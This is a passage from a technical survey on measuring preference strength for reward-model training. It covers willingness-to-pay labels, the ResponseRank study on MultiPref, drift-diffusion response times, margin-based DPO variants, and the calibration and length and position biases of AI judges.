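This study became part of a long dispute about contingent valuation, the use of surveys to price things that have no market, such as wildlife. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, thinks insensitivity to scope is probably the method's hardest problem to solve. He believes respondents often have no stable preferences and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". According to the OECD, Hausman would rather have no number than one from such a survey. He also objects that people's answers depend on whether they are asked to pay for a gain or accept compensation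 for a loss. CardinalPrefs annotators stated only what they would pay to gain the better response, and they might have named larger amounts as compensation for giving it up.

Defenders reply that the bird study is unrepresentative. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, by Richard Carson, cites more than 30 tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good, as evidence that people generally offer more for a larger amount. Offering the same sum for different amounts can also be reasonable, since someone who can spare only $80 for birds will offer $80 whether 20,000 or 200,000 are at risk.

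Economists also disagree about how large the response to scope should be. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) defends an earlier study by the same team against critics who accepted that its scope effect was statistically significant but considered it too small. The size of the effect also matters for training a reward model. If annotators pay 6 to correct a dangerous dose and 3 to correct an awkward sentence, they rank the two errors correctly, but training will treat two awkward sentences as equal to the dangerous dose.

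A developer could test for this by asking one group of annotators to price the correction of one error, a second group to price the correction of another, and a third to price both corrections together. In the experiment with three prompts, total payments usually predicted which model annotators preferred. That is encouraging, but the experiment is a weak test of proportionality because it checked only the direction of the preference.

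### Wealth and differences between annotators

Money measures the strength of a preference on a common scale only if an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose two annotators would benefit equally from a better answer, but one is richer and cares half as much about each dollar. The richer annotator might offer $10 and the other $5, and a reward model trained on the raw amounts would give the richer annotator's preferences twice the weight. Whitfill and Slocum assume that wealth has no effect on the amounts. This is reasonable for a single annotator and small sums, since spending a few dollars hardly changes what the next dollar is worth.

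To make annotators comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of those payments. They justify this with a theorem showing that multiplying all rewards by one constant leaves the best model unchanged. But each pair in the training data has only one annotator, so the correction multiplies payments on different prompts by different constants. In the example of the nurse and the poet, this kind of change alters which model is best.

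As with strength labels, standardizing works only if annotators receive similar mixtures of prompts. A developer could relax this condition by having every annotator price the same few dozen reference pairs. Dividing each annotator's amounts by their average for those pairs would correct for wealth and for a habit of naming high or low amounts, without confusing either with the difficulty of the prompts, but it would still erase real differences in how much annotators care.

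## Stated strength, agreement and response time compared on MultiPref

Developers can also infer preference strength, for example from how quickly an annotator chose or how many annotators made the same choice. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) compared these two signals with stated strength on a single dataset, using the same method to train a reward model on each.

### Three signals in one dataset

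For the MultiPref dataset, 227 annotators compared 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Four people judged each pair, two of them with a graduate degree in a relevant field. They could prefer either response, clearly or slightly, or report a tie. They also compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons for their choices. The interface recorded how long all this took. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268.

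To imitate a typical reward model dataset, Kaufmann and colleagues picked one of the four annotations at random as the training label and dropped ties, which made up about 26% of annotations. They then tested three signals of strength:

- Stated strength is whether the annotator's preference was clear or slight.
- Response time is how long the annotation took, with a shorter time indicating a stronger preference.
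- Agreement is the balance of all four annotations, in which a clear preference counts 1, a slight one 0.5 and a tie 0.

The agreement score is the average of four graded labels, so it combines stated strength with consensus. If three annotators clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (3 − 0.5)/4, or 0.625. Four slight preferences for A score 0.5. In the earlier example, a simple vote count would rank the spelling mistake above the hidden flaw, because 99% of annotators prefer the clean summary and only 84% prefer the sound plan. If annotators always call the first preference slight and the second clear, the average scores over many annotators are 0.49 and 0.68, which correctly puts the hidden flaw first.

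### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of a signal:

1. Put comparisons into groups within which the signal has a consistent meaning. Response times, for instance, need a separate group for each annotator, because some people work faster than others.
2. Write each comparison with the preferred response first, so that its reward difference Δ should be positive.
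3. Sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
4. Add an anchor with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom of the list.
5. Train the reward model to make this order as probable as possible under the Plackett–Luce model, with reward differences in place of the scores of single outputs.

For a group with a stronger preference (Δ₁) and a weaker one (Δ₂),

P(order) = e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1) × e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1)

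The anchor contributes the 1 in each denominator, since e⁰ = 1. If Δ₁ is 2 and Δ₂ is 0.5, the probability is 0.46 and the loss is 0.78. If the reward model swaps the two differences, the probability falls to 0.14 and the loss rises to 1.93. The Bradley–Terry losses for the two comparisons add up to 0.60 in both cases, because the preferred response has the higher reward in each comparison.

For a group of one, the formula becomes e^Δ / (e^Δ + 1), which is σ(Δ), the Bradley–Terry probability. So a developer can keep comparisons without a strength signal by putting each in its own group.

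Using only the order avoids deciding how much stronger "clear" is than "slight", or how much a second of response time should count. But the order doesn't directly show how far apart two strengths are.

### The Pearson Distance Correlation

To measure learned strength separately from accuracy, Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). For random pairs of outputs X and X′, with true reward u and predicted reward û,

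PDC = correlation between |u(X) − u(X′)| and |û(X) − û(X′)|

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, so the distances between them are 1, 2 and 3. A model that scores them 10, 12 and 16 has a PDC of 1, because its distances are exactly twice the true ones. A model that scores them 3, 2 and 0 also has a PDC of 1, even though it gets every preference backwards, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

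A PDC of 0 is meant to indicate that a model has learned nothing about distance, but a model that has learned only the order can still get a positive value. If it ranks these three responses correctly, the distance between the best and the worst is the largest, and this alone makes the correlation positive. The PDC is therefore more informative for comparing two methods than for judging one.

The PDC also requires true rewards, which exist only in simulations. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated small datasets of 50 training comparisons, with response times from five groups that worked at different speeds. These are averages over 100 trials:

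| Simulated choices and times | PDC, Bradley–Terry | PDC, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Noisy choices and times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all the comparisons in one list instead of in groups, the PDC fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, below plain Bradley–Terry.

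### Results over 30 training runs

For MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, running each method 30 times with a different data split each time. They tested the models on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2, where most questions require picking the one good response out of four, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Training method | RewardBench 2 (95% confidence interval) | RewardBench |
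|---|---|---|
| Ranked by agreement | 55.6% (±0.9) | 80.0% |
| Ranked by stated strength | 53.2% (±1.2) | 79.2% |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 52.6% (±1.0) | 78.4% |
| Ranked at random | 47.7% (±1.7) | 76.3% |
| Ranked by response time | 47.2% (±2.0) | 74.0% |

Agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.65, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which is compatible with no effect (p = 0.41). Response time did about as badly as a random order.

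The random ranking is a useful control because the ranking loss also reduces overfitting. Between the second and third pass through the data, plain Bradley–Terry's accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs fell from 74.2% to 70.9%. ResponseRank reached 72.2% even with a random ranking, so part of its advantage on these pairs does not come from strength. But on RewardBench 2, the random ranking lowered the score by 4.9 points, so the gain from agreement must come from the signal.

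Kaufmann and colleagues give two explanations for the small gain from stated strength. The first is that a comparison can only be ranked against others with different labels. Annotators chose "slight" more often than "clear", so 33.1% of comparisons had nothing to be ranked against and fell back to the ordinary loss. The second is that individual strength labels are noisy. Two additional tests favor the second explanation. Ranking by agreement still beat Bradley–Terry when groups were limited to two comparisons, and it lost its advantage on RewardBench 2 only when about 75% of the strength data was removed. Neither test imposed both restrictions at once, so a shortage of comparisons with different labels may still explain part of the result.

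The experiment can't establish that agreement is a better signal than stated strength, because the agreement score includes the stated strength of all four annotators, so the comparison is between one graded label and the average of four. Kaufmann and colleagues varied the weight of a slight preference from 0.25 to 0.75 and found little change, but they did not report a version in which slight and clear preferences count equally, which would show how much consensus contributes by itself.

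They also tested whether better reward models lead to better behavior in simulated robots and a driving task, using the true reward differences as the signal. Without added noise, ResponseRank produced a higher average final reward in three of four tasks. With only five runs per setting, most of the gaps were within the margin of error.

### The price of four labels

Ranking by agreement scored 53.1% with 70% of the training data, matching Bradley–Terry's 52.6% with all of it. But each pair needed four annotations to measure agreement. The full training set had about 7,800 pairs, so the agreement model used about 5,500 pairs and 22,000 annotations, nearly three times the 7,800 annotations used to train Bradley–Terry.

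A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of annotations and let Bradley–Terry use them on new pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues did not run this test, but their results suggest that new pairs could help as much as agreement does. Doubling the data from half the training set to all of it raised Bradley–Terry's score by 6.4 points. Four times as many annotations would allow two more doublings, and one doubling with half that effect would match the gain from agreement. Gains may level off, though, and the score did not rise between 90% and 100% of the data.

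A developer who already has four annotations per pair seems to gain more from using them for ranking than for soft labels. Kaufmann and colleagues converted the agreement score into a target probability for the Bradley–Terry loss, which raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points. A version that also took the direction of the preference from the average of all four annotations lowered the score by 0.4 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

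### The drift-diffusion model

The poor result for response time is surprising, because psychologists have often found that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. The drift-diffusion model explains why. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold, a for option A or −a for option B. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a rate equal to the difference in value, Δ. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time,

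P(A beats B) = σ(2aΔ)

average decision time = (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. The second adds information that choices lack, as these values for a = 1 show:

| Δ | A's win rate | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As Δ rises from 2 to 4, the win rate barely changes but the decision time halves. Decision time is therefore most useful for strong preferences, where observing another choice adds almost no information.

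If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the two formulas also imply that Δ/a equals the average choice divided by the average time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds an estimator on this relationship. The paper tests it on a system that repeatedly asks a person to choose between two options and must find the person's favorite within a time limit. With response times, the system picked the wrong favorite less often on all three datasets. The benefit was greatest for strong preferences, and it remained when the recorded times included the time people needed to take in the options.

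This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Li and colleagues simulated the test data from a drift-diffusion model, which they had fitted to each participant's real choices and response times. The tests therefore show how much response times would help if the model were right. Li and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) adapted the idea to neural reward models and passively collected data in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. Their loss function reduces the effect of errors in estimating the average response time. Training with it outperformed training on choices alone in synthetic and partly synthetic tests, including one with images. They caution that in language tasks, the time a person needs before starting to decide may depend on the text.

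### Response time and unequal noise

In theory, response times could remove the need to assume equal noise. If the noise variance is v instead of 1, the win rate becomes σ(2aΔ/v) and the average time becomes (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ/v), but dividing the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) by the average time still gives Δ/a. With a = 1, annotators who compare the two summaries have an average choice of 0.98 and an average time of 1.96, which gives the true strength of 0.5. For the two plans, the averages are 0.68 and 0.34, which gives the true strength of 2.

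But this requires annotators to spend almost six times as long on the spelling mistake as on the hidden flaw. Real annotators would more likely notice the spelling mistake at once and take a long time to find the flaw. The drift probably depends on how easy a difference is to see as well as how much it matters. If so, a quick response may be a better sign of confidence than of strength.

Response times could also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators slightly prefer A (Δ = 0.5) and 20% strongly prefer B (Δ = −3). A wins 59% of the choices, although the average Δ is −0.2, in favor of B. Under the model with a = 1, choices of B take 0.64 units of time on average and choices of A take 0.92, and this difference is evidence that the minority has the stronger preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*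 that choices and times together can recover the average preference even if every annotator is anonymous and judges only one pair. Their proof assumes that all annotators have the same threshold. If some are more cautious than others, their slowness can be mistaken for indifference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes a related argument for adapting a reward model to new people, which is not always possible with choices alone.

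Echenique and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on people's choices between payments at different times, which take far less reading than two chatbot answers. On MultiPref, response time correlated with text length at 0.47 for a typical annotator. Its correlation with agreement was only −0.05 overall, −0.08 within annotators, and −0.05 within annotators when comparisons were also grouped by length.

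Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the long form is responsible, since the recorded time includes rating strength, comparing the responses on three criteria and giving reasons. MultiPref has no separate time for the choice, so this can't be confirmed from its data. The time spent reading the responses might hide the signal even if annotators only had to click once. A future interface could record when the annotator first picks a response, before the other questions appear.

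### What disagreement can mean

Using agreement as a measure of strength assumes that annotators disagree because two responses are close in quality. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret disagreement this way. In the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, one pair split the votes 11 to 11, while in another all 22 votes went to the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each. The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. However, the mixed-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with expert ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on high-agreement pairs.

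Annotators can also disagree because each of them has a strong preference. Zhang and colleagues, whose analysis of HelpSteer2 found that disputes were often about taste, also examined MultiPref. In about 39% of its pairs, annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had a clear preference. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of these by hand and often found several causes for the same dispute:

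| Cause of disagreement in MultiPref | Share of disputed pairs |
|---|---|
| Length | 38% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% |
| Formatting | 20% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% |
| Safety concerns | 16% |
| Errors in a response | 14% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% |
| Technical complexity | 10% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53.

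Kaufmann and colleagues' agreement score can't distinguish strong opposing preferences from indifference. The score is 0 when each response gets two clear preferences, and also when each gets two slight ones. A low score is still reasonable if the developer wants to maximize the average reward, because the opposing preferences cancel out, but it is misleading if the developer wants to know when a model should ask what the user wants.

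Plain Bradley–Terry training handles disputed pairs worse than undisputed ones, because the reward model ends up about as confident on both. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on MultiPref's majority labels and measured the win probability it gave to whichever response it scored higher. The average was 79% for pairs without a dissenting annotator, 80% for disputed pairs, and 82% for pairs where annotators clearly preferred opposite responses. Training on every individual annotation lowered these figures to 67%, 66% and 69%, but they were still about the same for disputed and undisputed pairs.

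Their alternative is a reward model that predicts an average and a variance for each response, much like Thurstone's specimens with different scatters. It is trained on all the annotations, including whether each preference was slight or clear. It was about as accurate as Bradley–Terry at predicting preferences (66.4% against 66.3%) and better at detecting pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Bradley–Terry did worse than guessing at detecting these pairs, with an area under the curve of 0.458, compared with 0.615 for the alternative.

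## Strength and confidence supplied by AI judges

Measuring agreement requires several human annotations per pair, which is expensive. A language model can judge the same pair as often as a developer likes, and models now label much of the preference data used in training. Language models scored all the responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset that several studies below rely on.

An AI judge (a language model prompted to evaluate outputs) can supply a number in several ways. It can state a probability that output A is better, or score each output separately so that the developer can subtract the scores. The developer can also read off the probability that the model assigned to the token "A" before it answered, or ask many times and count how often it picks each output. With a reward model, the developer can use the difference between the two outputs' rewards.

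### Margins taken from reward models

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds Llama 2's margin to DPO. It sets the margin m from the gap between the two outputs' scores. In the main experiments, m was the logarithm of that gap, so it was negative for gaps below 1. For movie reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 2, a gap of 0.1 gives m = −2.3 and a gap of 1.8 gives m = 0.6. At the start of training, the first pair has about a seventh of the second pair's weight in the gradient.

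The scores in these experiments came from classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, and from people's 1-to-7 ratings for summaries, rather than from comparisons. With 8,000 or 9,000 training pairs, DPO with the offset cut toxicity almost by half while plain DPO barely reduced it, but the same classifier scores were used to set the margins and to measure success. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred the offset version to plain DPO in 48% to 62% of comparisons across five sampling temperatures. The average was 53.6%, with 100 prompts per temperature, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

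Many developers have no such scores, so they take the gap from a reward model trained on binary choices. This is circular because, as Amini and colleagues point out, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference but not its extent. Using its reward difference as a margin therefore adds no information about strength.

In the earlier example, the fitted differences were 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 1.7 for the hidden flaw. Suppose a developer uses these differences as margins and trains on the same annotators' choices, with a negative margin whenever an annotator chose the lower-scoring output. The best fit is then σ(Δ − m) = the true win rate, so Δ is the original difference plus m. Since m equals the original difference, both differences double, to 9.2 and 3.3. The spelling mistake still looks worse than the flaw, and the predicted win rate for the sound plan rises from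 84% to 97%.

The margin between a reward model's scores for two outputs can still be better evidence of confidence than a single annotator's choice, because the reward model has learned from many similar pairs. A model trained on ratings, like NVIDIA's regression model, can also supply information about strength. But the margin depends heavily on which model produces it. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the margins of an external reward model and those implied by a language model's own probabilities. Pairs with the widest possible margin under one reward model could be ambiguous under another that did about as well on RewardBench.

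*LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) computes margins without a reward model. It averages the differences between a language model's internal representations of harmless and harmful answers to get a direction for "safety". The margin for a new pair is the distance between its two answers along that direction, with the distances sorted into equally large groups. Training with these margins raised reward model accuracy by about 2%. But the harmless answers were template refusals such as "I cannot answer that", so the direction may partly measure how much an answer resembles a refusal.

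### Preferences over preferences

An AI judge can also compare two preferences directly. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, take one pair in which A beat B and another in which C beat D, and ask which preference is stronger. The idea comes from MACBETH, a 1994 method in decision analysis that builds cardinal scales from comparisons of differences. The two pairs can belong to different prompts, a case that the impossibility proof in the earlier discussion of money excluded. The nurse would call the preference for the better medical answer stronger than the preference for the better poem, and the poet would say the reverse.

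The answer sets a margin without anyone choosing a number. If Δₛ is the reward difference for the stronger preference and Δ_w the one for the weaker preference, the loss is

−log σ(Δₛ − Δ_w)

Training treats Δ_w as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also keep Δ_w between zero and a chosen maximum and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model, because the loss was unstable without these measures. If Δₛ is 1 and Δ_w is 2, the push on the stronger pair is 0.73, compared with 0.27 under plain DPO. Once Δₛ exceeds Δ_w, the push weakens but never stops, as with Llama 2's margin.

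They tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. Random sampling makes twice as many comparisons as there are preferences, so each preference appears about four times. Training pushes a preference only when it is the stronger of the two, so the strongest preferences get about four pushes, a typical one gets two and the weakest get almost none. Iterative sampling matches each preference with two weaker ones, so training pushes every preference equally often.

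In the first experiment, UltraFeedback's score gaps determined which preference was stronger. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The third column is the correlation between the model's reward differences and the score gaps. The fourth is how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's output above plain DPO's. The last is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval.

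| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correlation with score gaps | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – | 11.7% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Scaled loss | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Random sampling | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Iterative sampling was much better at telling outputs apart, but random sampling produced better outputs. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the weak preferences. Iterative sampling got more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones, and mistakes on strong preferences do more damage when the model writes its own answers.

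The high accuracy of iterative sampling doesn't come from information about strength. When the researchers replaced the strength labels with random ones, its accuracy rose slightly. But win rates and correlations fell for both sampling methods, so the real labels did help on those measures.

In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the preferences. It called 7.9% of the comparisons ties and otherwise agreed with the score gaps 75.4% of the time. With 5,000 training preferences, random sampling won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, and margins from scores won 56.9%. On AlpacaEval the two methods scored 11.1% and 10.4%, each with an error margin of more than a point. Outputs were also about 9% longer than plain DPO's, which may have helped in the comparison that wasn't adjusted for length.

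AI judges made all of these judgments. The 10,000 comparisons required reading 40,000 responses, whereas labeling the strength of each of the 5,000 preferences would have required reading 10,000. The extra reading would be a serious burden for human annotators, who may also find it harder to compare one medical answer's advantage over another with one poem's advantage over another than to choose "slightly better" for a single pair.

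### Weighting pairs by a small model's confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a very small model as the annotator. They trained a reward model with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of a dataset's human comparisons. It then labeled the other 70%, and they trained a larger language model on those labels. Each pair's loss was multiplied by

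C = 2(σ(Δ) − 0.5)

where Δ is the small model's reward difference in favor of the output it prefers. The weight is 0 when the two scores are equal, 0.46 when Δ is 1 and 0.96 when Δ is 4.

If p is the small model's win probability, the weight is 2p − 1. DPO starts with a reward difference of zero, where the gradient of the weighted loss has magnitude (2p − 1)/2, or p − 0.5. A soft label of p gives the same initial gradient. The methods differ later because only the weighted loss keeps widening the difference indefinitely.

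The weight measures confidence and gives no information about strength. If the win rates were correct, the pair with the spelling mistake would have a weight of 0.98 and the pair with the hidden flaw would have a weight of 0.68. Afzali and colleagues call the weight well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1, but that alone doesn't make it calibrated. The small models matched human choices on only about 64% of Anthropic's held-out comparisons.

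The main comparison is between this method and DPO on all the human labels. The scores measure how often a pretrained reward model rated the trained model's response higher than its starting version's.

| Data and trained model | All human labels | Small model's labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OPT 1.3B | 71.9% | 69.9% |
| Anthropic, Qwen 7B | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries, OPT 1.3B | 54.2% | 59.5% |
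| Reddit summaries, Qwen 7B | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The small model's labels did better in three of the four cases. The claim that 20% of the human labels can outperform the full set is based on a score of 70.3% against 69.7%. Each result comes from a single training run.

The measure may also favor the new method. Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned each language model on the preferred responses, which people chose in one condition and the small model chose in the other. The starting versions therefore differed, and a worse starting version is easier to improve on. A direct comparison between the two finished models, with people as judges, would be more convincing.

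The evidence for weighting over filtering is more consistent. Across three sets of Anthropic comparisons and two language models, weighting averaged 72.3%, while training on only the most confident 30% averaged 68.5%. Weighting by σ(Δ), which counts a 50/50 judgment half as much as a certain one, also did worse. These results fit Stiennon and colleagues' finding that uncertain human labels still have some value, but a small model's near-guesses should probably get very little weight.

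### Large or small margins

Developers often discard close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, distinguish two kinds of margin. The explicit margin is a reward model's difference between the outputs. The implicit margin is the difference according to the language model in training, computed from the probabilities it gives to the two outputs. They prefer pairs where the first is large and the second small:

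selection score = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

In such a pair, the reward model scores one response clearly higher, but the language model hasn't yet learned to favor it. Training on the top 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena Hard. It also beat training on pairs selected by either margin alone.

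The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Subtracting signed margins would give this pair a score of 11.7, among the highest in the dataset. With absolute values, its score is only 0.7. But the formula doesn't identify which model is mistaken, so it would also reject a pair on which the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, even though the language model could learn from such a pair.

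Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that DPO learns better from wide margins. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell steadily as the gaps narrowed. This may be because DPO only needs to widen the difference between two outputs' probabilities. When the outputs are similar, training can do this while making both less likely.

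Their solution is to use the close pairs differently. They first trained with DPO on pairs at least 0.5 points apart, then fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses from the other 7,387 pairs, ignoring the rejected ones. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
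|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| DPO, then fine-tuning on close pairs | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

The mixed method scored lower than DPO on Arena Hard, and it works only for the very closest pairs. When Pang and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 1, the length-adjusted score fell to 6.5%, below plain DPO. At a cutoff of 1.5, it was 3.8%, about the same as the model's score before training.

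Pang and colleagues also compared the method with stopping after the DPO stage, which amounts to discarding the close pairs. The final fine-tuning stage raised the length-adjusted win rate but not the unadjusted one. This suggests that the stage mainly shortened the answers, and Pang and colleagues say it counteracts overly long responses.

The close pairs may therefore have contributed good example answers but no useful preferences. Fine-tuning on the same number of preferred responses from wide-margin pairs would test this. The two studies are compatible on the main point, that plain DPO handles close pairs badly. Plain DPO treats the preference in a close pair as certain, so there might be less reason to discard these pairs with a method that uses soft labels. Both studies used scores from models, so a small gap between two scores could mean that the scorer missed an important difference.

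### Calibration of AI judges

Developers need accurate probabilities both to weight pairs and to convert the judge's answers into soft labels, but raw probabilities are often inaccurate. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o mostly reported 90–100% confidence but was right much less often. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 39 to 47 percentage points across three measures of confidence.

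Separate scores can also be too coarse to show a preference between similar responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and two similar responses to the same prompt received equal scores 66.5% of the time. When GPT-5 compared a matched set of pairs directly, it called only 3.9% of them ties. Many of the equal scores therefore hid differences that GPT-5 could detect, so a developer who subtracts such scores gets a margin of zero for many real preferences.

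Landesberg also found a calibration error of 0.12 when the judge stated the probability that A was better, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. The reference labels were stored quality scores, so this is not a direct test against human votes. Other studies have found token probabilities or repeated answers more reliable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of calibration measure can change which method looks better, even for identical answers.

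In Li, Li and colleagues (2025), *Judging with Confidence*, the goal was for a judge to predict the share of votes each response would get. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each test pair ten times in the role of different people. The researchers also swapped the order of the responses. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, they found:

| Source of the probability | Calibration error | Same winner after swapping | Average shift in probability |
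|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 0.118 | 73% | 0.22 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.087 | 81% | 0.17 |
| Token probability | 0.129 | 80% | 0.19 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.083 | 80% | 0.12 |
| Stated, after training with the Brier score | 0.088 | 89% | 0.10 |

Rescaling divides the judge's log-odds by a constant fitted to labeled pairs. This made the probabilities less extreme without changing the winners, and gave the lowest calibration error. Training with the Brier score as the reward also made the judge better at picking winners. It worked better with one vote on each of 50,000 pairs than ordinary fine-tuning did with ten votes on each of 5,000. For a fixed number of votes, labeling more pairs may therefore help more than measuring win rates precisely, but the two conditions also used different training methods. Li and colleagues tested the judges on human labels too, but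 measured only agreement with the majority, not whether the probabilities matched human vote shares.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses human votes to fit a constant that converts the judge's score gaps, averaged over both orders of the outputs, into probabilities. These probabilities were approximately calibrated for most combinations of judge and dataset, with an error of at most 0.07 for GPT-OSS-120B. However, each combination required its own constant, and the test excluded pairs that either the judge or the human voter called a tie. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a correction fitted to one task also works on another. Until developers have checked that it does, they need a separate sample of human votes for each new kind of prompt.

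### Position and length in the margin

A bias can change the size of a margin without changing the winner. Suppose a judge's log-odds should favor response A by 0.5, but the judge adds 1 in favor of whichever response comes second. The judge then gives A an 82% chance of being better if A comes second and a 38% chance if A comes first. Averaging the log-odds over both orders restores 0.5, or 62%. With a single order, the bias distorts the margin in every pair but can reverse the winner only when the true difference is below 1.

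Randomizing the order of the outputs turns order bias into noise, and judging both orders removes the bias if it is the same size each time. In *OSCAR* (2026), correcting for order effects reduced the error in predicting human votes from 0.569 to 0.560. This error is the average of −log(probability given to the actual vote), and always predicting 50% would score 0.693. Order effects therefore explained only a small part of the remaining error.

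Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct a judge's bias toward length, because the longer response stays longer. If a judge adds 0.5 for every extra hundred words, a correct answer that is 200 words longer than the other response gains a margin of 1 from length alone. A margin loss then trains the model to widen that gap, and a confidence weight makes the pair count more. Selecting pairs with wide margins also fills the dataset with pairs in which the longer response won. Reward models can have subtler biases too. *CHARM* (2025) found that they overvalue the responses of certain language models, and reduced the bias by adjusting their scores to match human votes in Chatbot Arena.

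A developer can estimate the effect of length by having people judge a sample of pairs, then fitting a model that predicts their votes from both the AI judge's score gap and the difference in length. AI evaluations alone may miss a bias toward length. If the judge that supplies the margins and the judge that evaluates the trained model both favor long answers, longer answers will look like better alignment.
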